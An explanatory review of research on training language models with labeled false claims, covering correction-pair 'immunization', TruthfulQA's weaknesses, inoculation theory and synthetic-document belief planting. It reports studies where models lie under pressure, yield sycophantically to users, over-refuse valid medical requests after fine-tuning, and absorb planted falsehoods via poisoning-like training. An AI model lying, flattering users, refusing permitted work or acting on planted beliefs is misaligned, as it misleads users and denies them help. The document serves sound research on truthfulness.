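# Does training on labeled falsehoods make language models more truthful?

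## How language models learn falsehoods, and how truthfulness is measured

A language model is a computer program that generates text after training on a very large collection of human writing. That writing contains mistakes, myths, rumors and lies, and models repeat some of them. Developers usually try to filter out false text before training. Some researchers propose keeping false statements in the training data as labeled falsehoods, each with a mark, warning or correction saying that it is false. They hope the model will learn to recognize and reject these claims, but it may instead learn them as if they were unlabeled.

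### Next-token prediction and the loss

Training works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes a text from left to right and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss measures how far off these predictions were. At each position, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the loss for the whole text is the sum over all positions.

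If a model is trained on the false sentence "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" and gives "arthritis" a probability of 0.2 after the first four words, the loss at that position is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss. If the probability of "arthritis" rises to 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.51. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true, so a true ending would be treated the same way.

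Suppose the sentence appears in many documents and ends with "arthritis" in seven out of ten. The average loss is lowest when the model gives "arthritis" a probability of 0.7, so a model that minimizes the loss matches how often people write that ending. Its prediction also depends on all the preceding text, so "arthritis" may be a likely ending on a home-remedy forum and an unlikely one in a rheumatology textbook. Much of the hope that labeled falsehoods can make models more truthful rests on this dependence on context.

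Developers first run this procedure over a huge general corpus, a stage called pretraining, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often questions with good answers. It changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, which is why *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists the idea of fine-tuning as a detachable filter over a neutral core among its misconceptions.

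### Two sources of false answers

A model can give a false answer because it failed to learn something. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that pretraining produces such errors even when the training text contains no errors. Their proof uses the model to classify statements from an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when classifying them this way. Two correction terms loosen this bound, but they are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays are the standard example because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once,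 a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The knuckle sentence differs because the model has learned its training text well, but the text is wrong. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) named such answers imitative falsehoods in *TruthfulQA*, meaning false answers that have a high likelihood on the training distribution. More data and a larger model should reduce ordinary ignorance, but they should also make the model better at imitating its training text, including the falsehoods.

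To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model they tried, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on control questions with the same syntax but no misconception behind them, which supports the imitation explanation. The 58% needs careful interpretation because the test was designed to be hard for GPT-3. The team discarded draft questions that GPT-3 consistently got right, and 437 of the 817 questions came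 through that filter.

Larger models no longer tend to score worse on TruthfulQA. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, reported that the most capable models often score highest, and that scores seem to improve with scale even among base models. Base models, which are trained only to imitate their corpus, still score well below chat models of similar general ability. Evans and colleagues attribute much of the difference to post-training, the tuning that follows pretraining.

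### What is wrong with TruthfulQA

Many studies of truthfulness still use TruthfulQA as a standard test, so its weaknesses matter for any work that relies on it. Most of these studies use a multiple-choice form, which Lin and colleagues offered only as a supplement to free-form answers.

The original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA paired one correct answer with several wrong ones, some of which were paraphrases of each other. A test-taker could discard the paraphrases and pick the odd one out. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% this way without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded with a new version that offers one right and one wrong answer.

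The new version only partly fixed the problem. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on the new version's answer options without the questions, and it chose correctly 83% of the time. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reached 68.9% using six crude features of the answer's wording, such as its length and its number of negations. Most of the predictive power came from negation because, according to the paper's companion page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This difference is partly to be expected, since the questions concern misconceptions and "no" is often the right reply. Namjoo and colleagues have released a subset of 476 question pairs in which the six features barely help to identify the true answer.

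This probably doesn't mean that past TruthfulQA scores are wrong in general. Evans and colleagues found that nearly all models did better with two options than with the full list, which is hard to explain if the models had been relying on picking the odd one out. But a model could learn such a shortcut during fine-tuning, which is common in research on labeled falsehoods. For example, a model trained on many corrections that begin with "No" might score higher on TruthfulQA because it has learned to say no more often.

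The answer key also has problems. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) checked the mistakes of a large Llama model and concluded that more than 200 answers scored as incorrect, about a quarter of the test, could have been correct. The usual scoring method compares the probabilities of the listed answers, so an answer can score highest because its tone resembles the model's own. Some reference answers are disputable or out of date. According to one, recreational cannabis is illegal in all Asian countries, but Thailand decriminalized it for a time after the test was published. Bang and colleagues also consider the test saturated, because its questions have leaked into training data.

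A more serious problem with multiple-choice tests is that choosing an answer is a different task from producing one. Chandak and colleagues show a question on which the model DeepSeek-V3 picks the right option from a list but writes a wrong answer when given the question alone. They also graded a model's answers to competition mathematics problems in several ways and measured how well each method agreed with the true result. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, multiple-choice grading scored 0.26. When the model answered freely and a second model compared its answer with the reference, the score was 0.97.

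### Recognition, assertion and persuasion

"Truthful" can therefore mean several things, including three distinct abilities. Recognition is telling true statements from false ones when asked to judge them. Assertion is answering freely without stating falsehoods as true. Resistance to persuasion is keeping a correct answer when a user, a document or a series of arguments favors a wrong one.

Language models can know a fact and still fail to use it when a request contradicts it. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models that could match generic and brand names for the same drug, such as acetaminophen and Tylenol, almost perfectly. They then asked the models for text that presupposed a difference between the two, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied in 50 cases out of 50, while the most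 resistant model, Llama3-70B, refused 21 times. When the prompt allowed the models to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected the request and gave the right reason in 47 cases out of 50.

The gap between recognizing the truth and stating it also appears when models are under pressure to lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models about a fact in neutral terms, then put them in a situation that rewarded misstating it, such as drafting a press statement. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's neutral answer. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% to 63%. Models trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers but, if anything, lied more.

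A model can also avoid asserting falsehoods without being able to recognize them. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, and they point out that a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful by this definition. Their test therefore also scores whether answers are informative. The best version of GPT-3 was both truthful and informative on 21% of questions, compared with 87% for the human.

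Models can also be persuaded to give false answers. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) put yes-or-no questions to six models, argued for the wrong answer over several turns, and asked the question again separately after each turn. On general factual questions, persuasion turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 16% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and in about 96% for the small Llama 3.2-3B. Larger models were not always more resistant, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 held out better on average than the 72-billion one. GPT-4o-mini was also among the models that wrote the false drug comparison every time. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the model was fairly hard to argue out of an answer even though it readily wrote a falsehood on request.

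In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), all three models tested sometimes switched to a user's wrong belief when the user merely stated it, without arguing for it. Answers that were uncertain at first were especially likely to change. With reasoning turned on, 56.1% of Qwen's uncertain answers became wrong answers that agreed with the user. The apparent source of a claim matters too. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a test of 20 models, which accepted errors in realistic hospital discharge notes more often than errors in social media conversations.

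Even a good test of all three abilities would not measure how models act on what they have learned. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities and then had them answer questions and play a card game that used the same facts. Asked directly, the models chose the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models with matched truthful training. More worryingly, the models still answered direct questions about some facts correctly but shifted toward the false answer in the game. Whether a model has internalized a claim, meaning that it treats the claim as true when answering later questions, can thus depend on which questions a researcher asks.

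### How a false statement enters training

A false claim can appear in training data in six main forms, and the training signal differs in each.

| Form | How the knuckle claim would appear | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled | The bare sentence in a web page | Producing the claim |
| Warning in the text | The sentence, with a notice that it is false | Producing the notice and the claim |
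| Source tag | The sentence after a marker for an unreliable site | Producing the claim after that marker |
| Prompt to be corrected | The claim in a user's message, a correction as the reply | Producing the correction |
| Tokens made less likely | The sentence, with a penalty on "arthritis" | Giving "arthritis" a lower probability |
| Worse of two answers | The claim beside a true answer that a rater preferred | Favoring the true answer over the false one |

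Of these forms, the warning most resembles how people caution each other. But if the whole passage counts toward the loss, training pushes the model to predict "arthritis" as strongly as it would if the sentence appeared alone. The warning helps only if the model learns to make its prediction depend on the warning and does not carry the claim over to contexts without one. A source tag works the same way, with a short marker in place of a sentence.

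A correction pair puts a false claim in the prompt and a fact-checked correction in the target response. Developers can compute the loss on the response alone, so that the model is not directly trained to write the claim. Model immunization is a proposal to train models this way. Loss masking, which is milder than penalizing tokens, leaves the false words visible to the model but does not train it to produce them.

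### The argument over filtering

The case for filtering is that the training loss rewards a model for reproducing whatever the corpus contains. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) found that a small model trained on toxic Reddit posts in the ordinary way produced much more toxic output than one trained without them. They add that suppressing such output afterwards is brittle, because attackers can often undo the suppression. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026), a perspective piece by specialists in online trust and safety, describes state campaigns and content farms that plant false material for models to learn. It also cites early research suggesting that a small, fixed number of documents can poison a model of any size. The piece recommends strict curation,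 but would keep some information about a common financial scam, with context, and remove the many repetitions of it.

The case against filtering falsehoods out of training data is that users will present them to the deployed model anyway. Wang and colleagues argue that filtering leaves models poorly equipped to recognize the kind of content that was removed. In their experiment, the model trained without toxic text was the worst at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, as measured by a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Adding harmless posts from the same website did not help. Models that saw the toxic words but were not rewarded for producing them did best. It is uncertain whether this carries over to false claims, because an insult is often recognizable from its wording, while a false sentence may differ from a true one by a single "not".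 This also makes falsehoods hard to filter, and Ferentinos and colleagues concede that telling fact from fiction on the open internet is extremely difficult. Even a perfect filter would not be enough, since Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained on error-free text still makes things up.

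## Fine-tuning on false claims paired with corrections

Users will bring false claims to a model even if its developers filter such claims out of the training data, but developers can train the model on how to reply. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose one way to do this, which they call "model immunization", in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. They take claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, write a correction for each, and mix a small share of these pairs into ordinary fine-tuning data. The name compares the procedure to vaccination, in which a controlled exposure prepares the body for later infections.

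### What the training rewards

In a correction pair, a user might write "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", and the target response might be "No, studies have found no link between the two." If the loss covers only the response, training makes the correction more likely after someone else has made the claim. Raza and colleagues describe this as training response behavior, rather than training the model to sort statements into true and false.

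An early version of their paper, which used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 500 debunked claims, gives an example of the intended change. When asked whether COVID-19 vaccines implant microchips, the original model answered that some people worry about this and that the evidence is limited. The fine-tuned model answered no and called the idea a debunked conspiracy theory.

Raza and colleagues also write that the training objective penalizes the model for endorsing a false claim. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, that penalty is indirect. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so making the correction more likely makes other replies, including agreement, less likely. Corrections also tend to repeat the falsehood's words. A target such as "vaccines do not contain microchips" trains the model to write "microchips" after "do not contain", so the model still has to learn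 that the negation matters.

This training is meant to teach the model to reject false claims it has never seen. Raza and colleagues argue that misinformation has recurring linguistic patterns, including vague attributions ("some experts believe"), questions that presuppose something false, invented studies and emotional language. Deleting particular false claims from the training data leaves these patterns in place, whereas a model that learns to respond to the patterns could resist new claims on other topics. But true statements also contain hedges and emotional language, and the knuckle sentence has none of the listed features, so a model that relied on style would reject some true claims and accept some false ones.

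### The objection that this poisons the model

An attacker could also corrupt a model by training it on falsehoods, and Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their method would do the same without clear labels. They therefore want every claim to carry an explicit false label and a correction. They would quarantine the claims in a separate store, with a record of each claim's source and use, so that nobody later mixes them into data meant to teach facts. They would also include only thoroughly discredited claims and publish what the collection contains, so that outsiders can tell immunization from covert poisoning.

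These rules protect against careless or malicious people, but a model might still internalize a falsehood that is correctly labeled. Correction pairs provide some protection against this because the claim stays in the prompt. To test this directly, researchers could ask the fine-tuned models about the claims they were trained on, in new wordings and without a user asserting them. The published results cover new claims and general tests instead.

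### Three experiments

For their main experiment, Raza and colleagues collected 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science from fact-checking organizations such as PolitiFact, Health Feedback and Snopes. They mixed these with 30,609 truthful question-answer pairs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset whose answers come from short passages, so false claims made up 5% of the examples. They then fine-tuned four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters by training a small set of added weights. Training each model took about two hours on a single processor.

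Average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the average rejection rate on 200 held-out false claims rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. The smallest model, Phi-3-mini, gained 26.5 points in rejection rate, and the other three gained 31.5 points each. With 200 claims, the standard error of a single rejection rate is about 3 points, so these gains are too large to be due to chance. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, fell by only half a point on average.

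In a second experiment, a model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political claims, an average of 65.2% on the two unfamiliar topics. The results don't include a rejection rate before training for each topic, but the four original models in the first experiment rejected between 41.5% and 51.0% of a mixed set of claims. If the rates before training were similar here, training on health claims raised rejection on the other topics by roughly 14 to 24 percentage points.

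The third experiment varied the dose, meaning the share of correction pairs in the fine-tuning data, for one of the models, Mistral-7B.

| Dose | TruthfulQA (%) | Rejection rate (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.3 | 47.5 | 58.4 |
| 2% | 47.8 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| 5% | 55.8 | 79.0 | 57.9 |
| 10% | 57.2 | 83.5 | 57.1 |
| 20% | 56.8 | 85.0 | 55.2 |

Raza and colleagues recommend a dose of 5% to 10%. Most of the benefit arrives by 5%, and at 20% the MMLU score is 3.2 points below the original. The best dose can't be identified more precisely from the table, because the three highest TruthfulQA scores are within 1.4 points of each other, less than the standard error of any one of them. Going from 10% to 20% also added only three rejections out of 200.

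### Did the corrections cause the gains?

The scores in the 0% row match those of Mistral-7B before any fine-tuning, so the row doesn't show what happens when a model trains on the 30,609 truthful pairs alone. Raza and colleagues report no such control, so their before-and-after comparison combines the effect of the correction pairs with the effect of fine-tuning on any data.

The other rows give some evidence that the corrections had an effect. Mistral's rejection rate rose by another 14.5 points between the 2% and 5% doses, and because both of those models had also trained on truthful pairs, that increase is hard to explain without the corrections. Their role in the first 17-point increase, between 0% and 2%, is more doubtful. The doses may also differ in other ways, because 1,611 claims can't make up 20% of the data unless the team repeated them, added new ones or dropped most of the truthful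 pairs.

Another weakness is that some of the 12-point gain on TruthfulQA may come from the test's bias toward answers that begin with "no", since fact-checkers' corrections often open with a negation. Testing the models on the balanced subset that Namjoo and colleagues released would show how much of the gain remains.

Raza and colleagues also don't report how often the models rejected true claims, which is a more serious gap. Every fine-tuning example that asked the model to judge a claim used a false one, while the truthful examples were questions with answers. A model could fit these data by learning to contradict every claim a user makes, and it would then reject all 200 test claims.

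The models can't have followed that rule strictly, because the health-trained model would then have rejected political claims as often as health claims. But a milder tendency to contradict users would also raise the rejection rate on every topic, which would look the same as a skill that transfers. MMLU can't detect this tendency because its questions don't include a user's claim to contradict. Testing the models on two hundred true claims in the same format would have shown how often they wrongly reject true claims. How much those errors matter in practice depends on how many of users' claims are true.

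Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained heavily on health misinformation might refuse to discuss vaccines at all, and they leave measuring this risk to future work. They also describe their argument as mainly conceptual and point out that new falsehoods appear faster than anyone can collect them. Fact-checks exist mostly in widely spoken languages, and people sometimes disagree about what counts as misinformation.

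The starting scores were also low because the models date from 2023 and 2024. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (2026), newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5, rejected all eleven vaccine myths tested, whether or not the user claimed to believe them. Training on correction pairs therefore has less room to improve newer models, at least on well-known myths.

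### Evidence from similar training

Independent replications of these experiments are hard to find, but other teams have trained models on similar pairs and made some of the missing comparisons.

*Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studies questions with a false premise, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" Large models of the time often answered as if the premise were true, even when they rejected it if asked about it directly. Twenty annotators wrote 2,365 such questions, each with an explanation of what was wrong. They then changed each question as little as possible to make it sensible. For instance, they replaced Edison with Bill Gates in a request to name software Edison developed. A model trained on both versions can't succeed by rejecting every question of a certain form.

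Before training, an 11-billion-parameter model called MACAW challenged 8.7% of the false premises. After training on 1,187 of these question pairs, it caught 88.8%. But it also wrongly flagged 12.6% of ordinary science questions from another dataset and answered those questions much less well. When Hu and colleagues mixed ordinary questions into the training, false alarms on them fell to 1.4% and the model regained most of its lost answer quality. It still caught 85.6% of the false premises.

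This result supports using truthful question-answer pairs in immunization, since they can keep a model from treating ordinary questions as traps. It also shows their limits, because the precision and recall that Hu and colleagues report imply that MACAW still flagged about 12% of the sensible questions that closely resembled the false-premise ones. The equivalent in immunization would be true claims that closely resemble the false ones.

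Chen and colleagues found that models would write false comparisons of identical drugs, and tried to correct this by fine-tuning. They collected refusals from three GPT models, using prompts that allowed refusal and reminded the models to recall the facts. They then used 300 examples about 50 drugs to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B to give those refusals without the hints.

GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate for requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training set rose from 12% to 100% after fine-tuning, and Llama3-8B's rose from 30% to 99%. The two models gave the correct reason in 79% and 70% of cases, respectively. They also improved on requests outside medicine, such as ones that treated a writer and the writer's pseudonym as two people. The models could already match the drug names, so the training seems to have taught them to act on knowledge they already had.

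Chen and colleagues also tested valid requests, including ones based on real drug recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 out of 20 and Llama3-8B with 12 out of 20. The researchers consider this a successful balance, partly because the models explained their refusals. That seems generous, because although the sample is small, refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a considerable drawback in a medical assistant. Despite these refusals, both models scored about as well as before on ten general benchmarks, which is a good reason not to treat stable MMLU scores as evidence against over-refusal.

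An experiment on scams and false notices includes the control that the immunization work lacks. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated tools for tasks such as sending payments and submitting forms. One notice falsely announced that a university was closing and that students had to resubmit their financial aid applications by 5 PM. The team fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the correct action. Control models received the same amount of training on genuine notices only. They tested the models on 204 real scam messages and false claims from outside the training data.

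| Model | Stage | Harmful actions on false messages (%) | Correct actions on genuine requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | 77.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine notices only | 97.2 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False and genuine notices | 27.3 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Before training | 86.8 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Genuine notices only | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | False and genuine notices | 15.5 | 83.9 |

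Training on genuine notices alone made both models more willing to act on false ones, so a before-and-after comparison understates the effect of the false examples. For Llama, that comparison shows a reduction of 50 points, while the comparison with the control shows 70. If training on SQuAD also makes a model more compliant, the published gains from immunization could be too low, but the size of the effect is unknown without a control.

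The protection was also less stable than the table suggests. In that test, the models rated how trustworthy each message was before they received the request to act on it. Without the rating step, the rate of harmful actions after training on false notices rose to 43.8% for Gemma and 70.9% for Llama, whose three training runs varied so much that the true improvement over the control could be zero. The share of genuine requests handled correctly also increased, to at least 99% for both models.

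Kanaan and colleagues trained the models to refuse suspicious requests, not to correct false statements about the world. Many of the notices came from fictional organizations, so the models couldn't check them against anything learned in training. They must have relied largely on the wording and the kind of action requested. In one published training pair, the false notice threatens students with the loss of their funding, while the genuine one calmly announces a volunteer fair. Such pairs teach a model to treat threats and urgency as warning signs, which helps against scams but might lead it to accept a politely worded falsehood.

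### The human research behind the analogy

The vaccine analogy comes from inoculation theory in social psychology. The theory holds that people can build resistance to persuasion by meeting a weakened form of an argument in advance (*Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks*). Prebunking applies the theory by refuting false information before people encounter it.

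William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis ran the classic experiments in 1961. They chose beliefs that hardly anyone questioned, such as the value of regular toothbrushing. Some students read arguments in favor of a belief, while others read short arguments against it together with refutations. When the students later read a stronger attack on the belief, those who had seen the refutations held on to it better. This protection also extended to attacks the students hadn't seen before, which is the kind of transfer that immunization needs.

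Modern versions of inoculation usually teach people to recognize manipulation techniques. In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested short videos about techniques such as emotional language and scapegoating. The videos helped viewers recognize the techniques in laboratory studies, and a YouTube campaign improved recognition by about 5%. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* reports that some benefits of inoculation seem to last beyond the initial session.

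However, someone who can recognize a technique may still be unable to tell true from false. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed earlier experiments and found that people who had played inoculation games mainly became more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. Measuring only how often people or models reject false claims would make this change look like success.

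The analogy is weak in other ways too. McGuire and Papageorgis protected beliefs that people already held, but before training, the models in the immunization experiments rejected fewer than half of the false claims on average. The procedure was therefore closer to treatment than to vaccination. The false claims were also presented at full strength, and "dose" referred to their share of the training data. In McGuire's account, warning people of an attack motivates them to prepare counterarguments. Fine-tuning only makes the target responses more likely, and whether this helps with new claims depends on which features of the examples the model has learned to use.

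Kanaan and colleagues tested the analogy more directly by placing warnings and prebunking messages in the prompts of five models, with no additional training. A plain warning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 points in four of the models. Adding a weakened example and a refutation, which make the message an inoculation, did no better than the warning in any model. In an earlier, smaller test with one model and 20 hand-written notices, the rate of harmful actions was 23% with a worked example and 44% with a warning, so examples may sometimes help.

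The shared vocabulary has also caused some confusion. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a 2026 commentary in which two Cambridge psychologists argue that language models need immunization, and quotes them on the benefits of "inoculation prompting". In that technique, developers take training examples that show an unwanted behavior and add an instruction asking for it, so that the model is less likely to behave that way when the instruction is absent. The technique doesn't pair false claims with corrections, so its success is not evidence that training on such pairs works.

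Research on how people remember warnings is less encouraging. People tend to rate a statement as more believable after hearing it repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *How Warnings About False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005), Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues repeatedly told older adults that certain claims were false. The repetition helped them identify the claims as false at first, but three days later it made them more likely to remember the claims as true, seemingly because they remembered the claims but forgot the warnings. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, concluded that corrections rarely backfire in this way, and other experiments found that warning people beforehand weakens the illusory truth effect without removing it. Language models don't forget as people do, but they could also learn a claim better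 than its label, especially when they train on the full text of a document containing both.

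## Training on documents that say they are false

Most false text comes in articles, posts and transcripts rather than in correction pairs. Some of these documents carry a notice that their contents are wrong. Ordinary training on a document with such a notice trains the model to predict the false claim as well as the notice.

### What the loss rewards

Suppose a document consists of the warning "The next sentence is false" followed by "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis." By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole text equals the probability of the warning multiplied by the probability of the claim given the warning. The loss is a negative logarithm, so the product becomes a sum:

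−ln P(warning, claim) = −ln P(warning) − ln P(claim | warning)

Training lowers the last term by making the claim more probable after the warning. The formula doesn't include the claim's probability without a warning, so two very different models can fit the document equally well, as in these made-up numbers for the word "arthritis".

| | Model that has internalized the claim | Model that only repeats it after warnings |
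|---|---|---|
| Probability after the warning | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Loss at this word in the labeled document | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Probability without the warning | 0.9 | 0.05 |

Other training texts could distinguish between the two models. A medical page that ends the sentence differently, with no warning before it, would raise the first model's loss but not the second's. But if every text that mentions the claim also carries the warning, the outcome depends on how training happens to change the weights.

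There are some reasons to expect the first model. The weights that link knuckle cracking to arthritis probably have much the same effect with or without a warning in front. If every document on the subject opens with a warning, checking for it also doesn't improve a language model's predictions. And if the wording is always the same, the language model soon predicts it almost perfectly. The warning then adds almost nothing to the loss, while the varied text after it continues to change the weights.

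In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) obtained both outcomes from one training method. They wanted a model for safety tests that would accept any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They put a false fact in the tag, followed it with a document that treated the fact as true, and computed the loss on the document alone. The same reasoning applies even though the tag was not a warning, because the loss depends only on the document's probability given the tag.

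They trained models on the same documents at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. After 64 steps, all three models accepted the facts equally often when the tag was present. Without the tag, the model trained at the lowest rate accepted them no more often than before training, while the models trained at two and four times that rate accepted them more often.

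### Planting a claim with synthetic documents

To find out which kind of model labeled documents produce, researchers need claims that the model did not already accept. They can use synthetic document fine-tuning, which means having one model write thousands of documents that treat a chosen claim as true, then training another model further on those documents. Anthropic researchers described the method in early 2025 as a way to change what a model believes.

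*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used it to plant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, normally one per copy of the model. The facts were sorted into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a particular event |
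| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Apparent on closer inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

For each claim, the team started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. The description for a claim about financial markets and the Fibonacci sequence included an invented researcher named Dr. Elena Marconi, a discovery in 2018, and brain scans that explained the effect. A language model then listed types of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It proposed specific documents of each type, then wrote and revised them.

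The team mixed the resulting 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with egregious claims. When the team trained instead on paraphrases of the original description, which were less varied, models repeated the claim when asked about it but applied it less often elsewhere.

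### How to tell whether the model believes it

A model might repeat a planted claim without using it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth, meaning how far the model treats the claim like something it learned in pretraining. Most of their tests measure behavior, but some use linear probes.

One planted falsehood was that cakes should bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). In a downstream task, the model might write code for a smart oven, where the claim is relevant but not mentioned in the request. Questions about causal implications covered consequences of the claim, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. Other questions required rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly the ovens wear out.

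The remaining tests challenged the claim. In one, the prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a passage that asserted the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet debated the model for four turns, pointing out contradictions. A judge model decided whether each answer fit the false version of the world or the true one. The team excluded ambiguous answers from the reported rates.

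Models mostly held to the planted claims in these tests unless the claims were egregious. One model, asked to repair an underperforming trading algorithm, built its solution around the Fibonacci claim and cited Marconi's research. In debates, models often tried to persuade their opponent that the planted claim was true. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a separate test with Qwen3-32B. When the team instead gave a model the false fact in a persuasive prompt, without training, the model used it in its work but often gave it up under pressure.

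Training on egregious claims had less consistent effects. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text asserting it. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar inconsistency with their card game.

A later experiment, reported in *Social Priors* (2026), suggests that this persistence isn't limited to isolated facts. Researchers trained Qwen3-32B on documents that described AI assistants' users as either well-meaning or hostile. The resulting models still differed in their estimates of users' motives after a system message about false information.

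### What happened when the documents carried a disclaimer

Slocum and colleagues then repeated the training with labels. The simplest label, placed at the start of every document, said that the document was synthetic and that someone had put it into the training data to make models "believe something false". A longer label also summarized the false story and identified the untrue parts. A more conspicuous one introduced the text as "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

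They also tested labels in synthetic chats in which the assistant's answers to a user's questions supported the false claim. They put the label at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply, and computed the loss on both sides of the conversation.

| Label | Format | Belief in egregious facts | Belief in more plausible facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short disclaimer | Documents | Weaker | Little or no change |
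| Disclaimer naming the false parts | Documents | Weaker | Little or no change |
| "Makebelievistan" notice | Documents | Weaker | Little or no change |
| Disclaimer in the user's message | Chats | Weaker | No change |
| Disclaimer in the assistant's reply | Chats | Slightly less weak than in the row above | No change |
| Instruction to pretend | Documents | None | Weaker on some tests |
| Instruction to pretend | Chats | None | None |

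When asked whether the labeled documents were trustworthy, the models found the disclaimer and recognized the documents as false. In most domains, the original Llama model rated even the unlabeled documents as obviously synthetic. So the models could recognize false documents, but this ability either played no part in training or didn't stop them from learning the contents.

Training also weakened that ability. Trained models rated the documents as more realistic than the original model had, and for some plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web pages. This makes sense if a reader judges a document partly by whether its claims seem true, but it means a model can't be relied on to detect later that its training material was false.

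General information about synthetic document fine-tuning didn't make models less likely to accept the planted facts either. The team trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of Anthropic's article about the method before planting a claim, and gave others the article in their prompt afterwards. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions named in the documents also made little difference.

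The models could learn to make some of their behavior depend on how a document began. In the standard procedure, every synthetic document starts with a short marker that is excluded from the loss, while the web pages in the training data have no marker. Models trained this way brought up the planted subject in unrelated conversations less often than models trained without the marker, but they still gave the false answer when asked about it. This may be because the web pages gave the model many unmarked examples that didn't mention the subject, which trained it not to bring up the subject when the marker was absent. Few if any of those pages would have denied the planted claim, so they did little to train the model to deny it.

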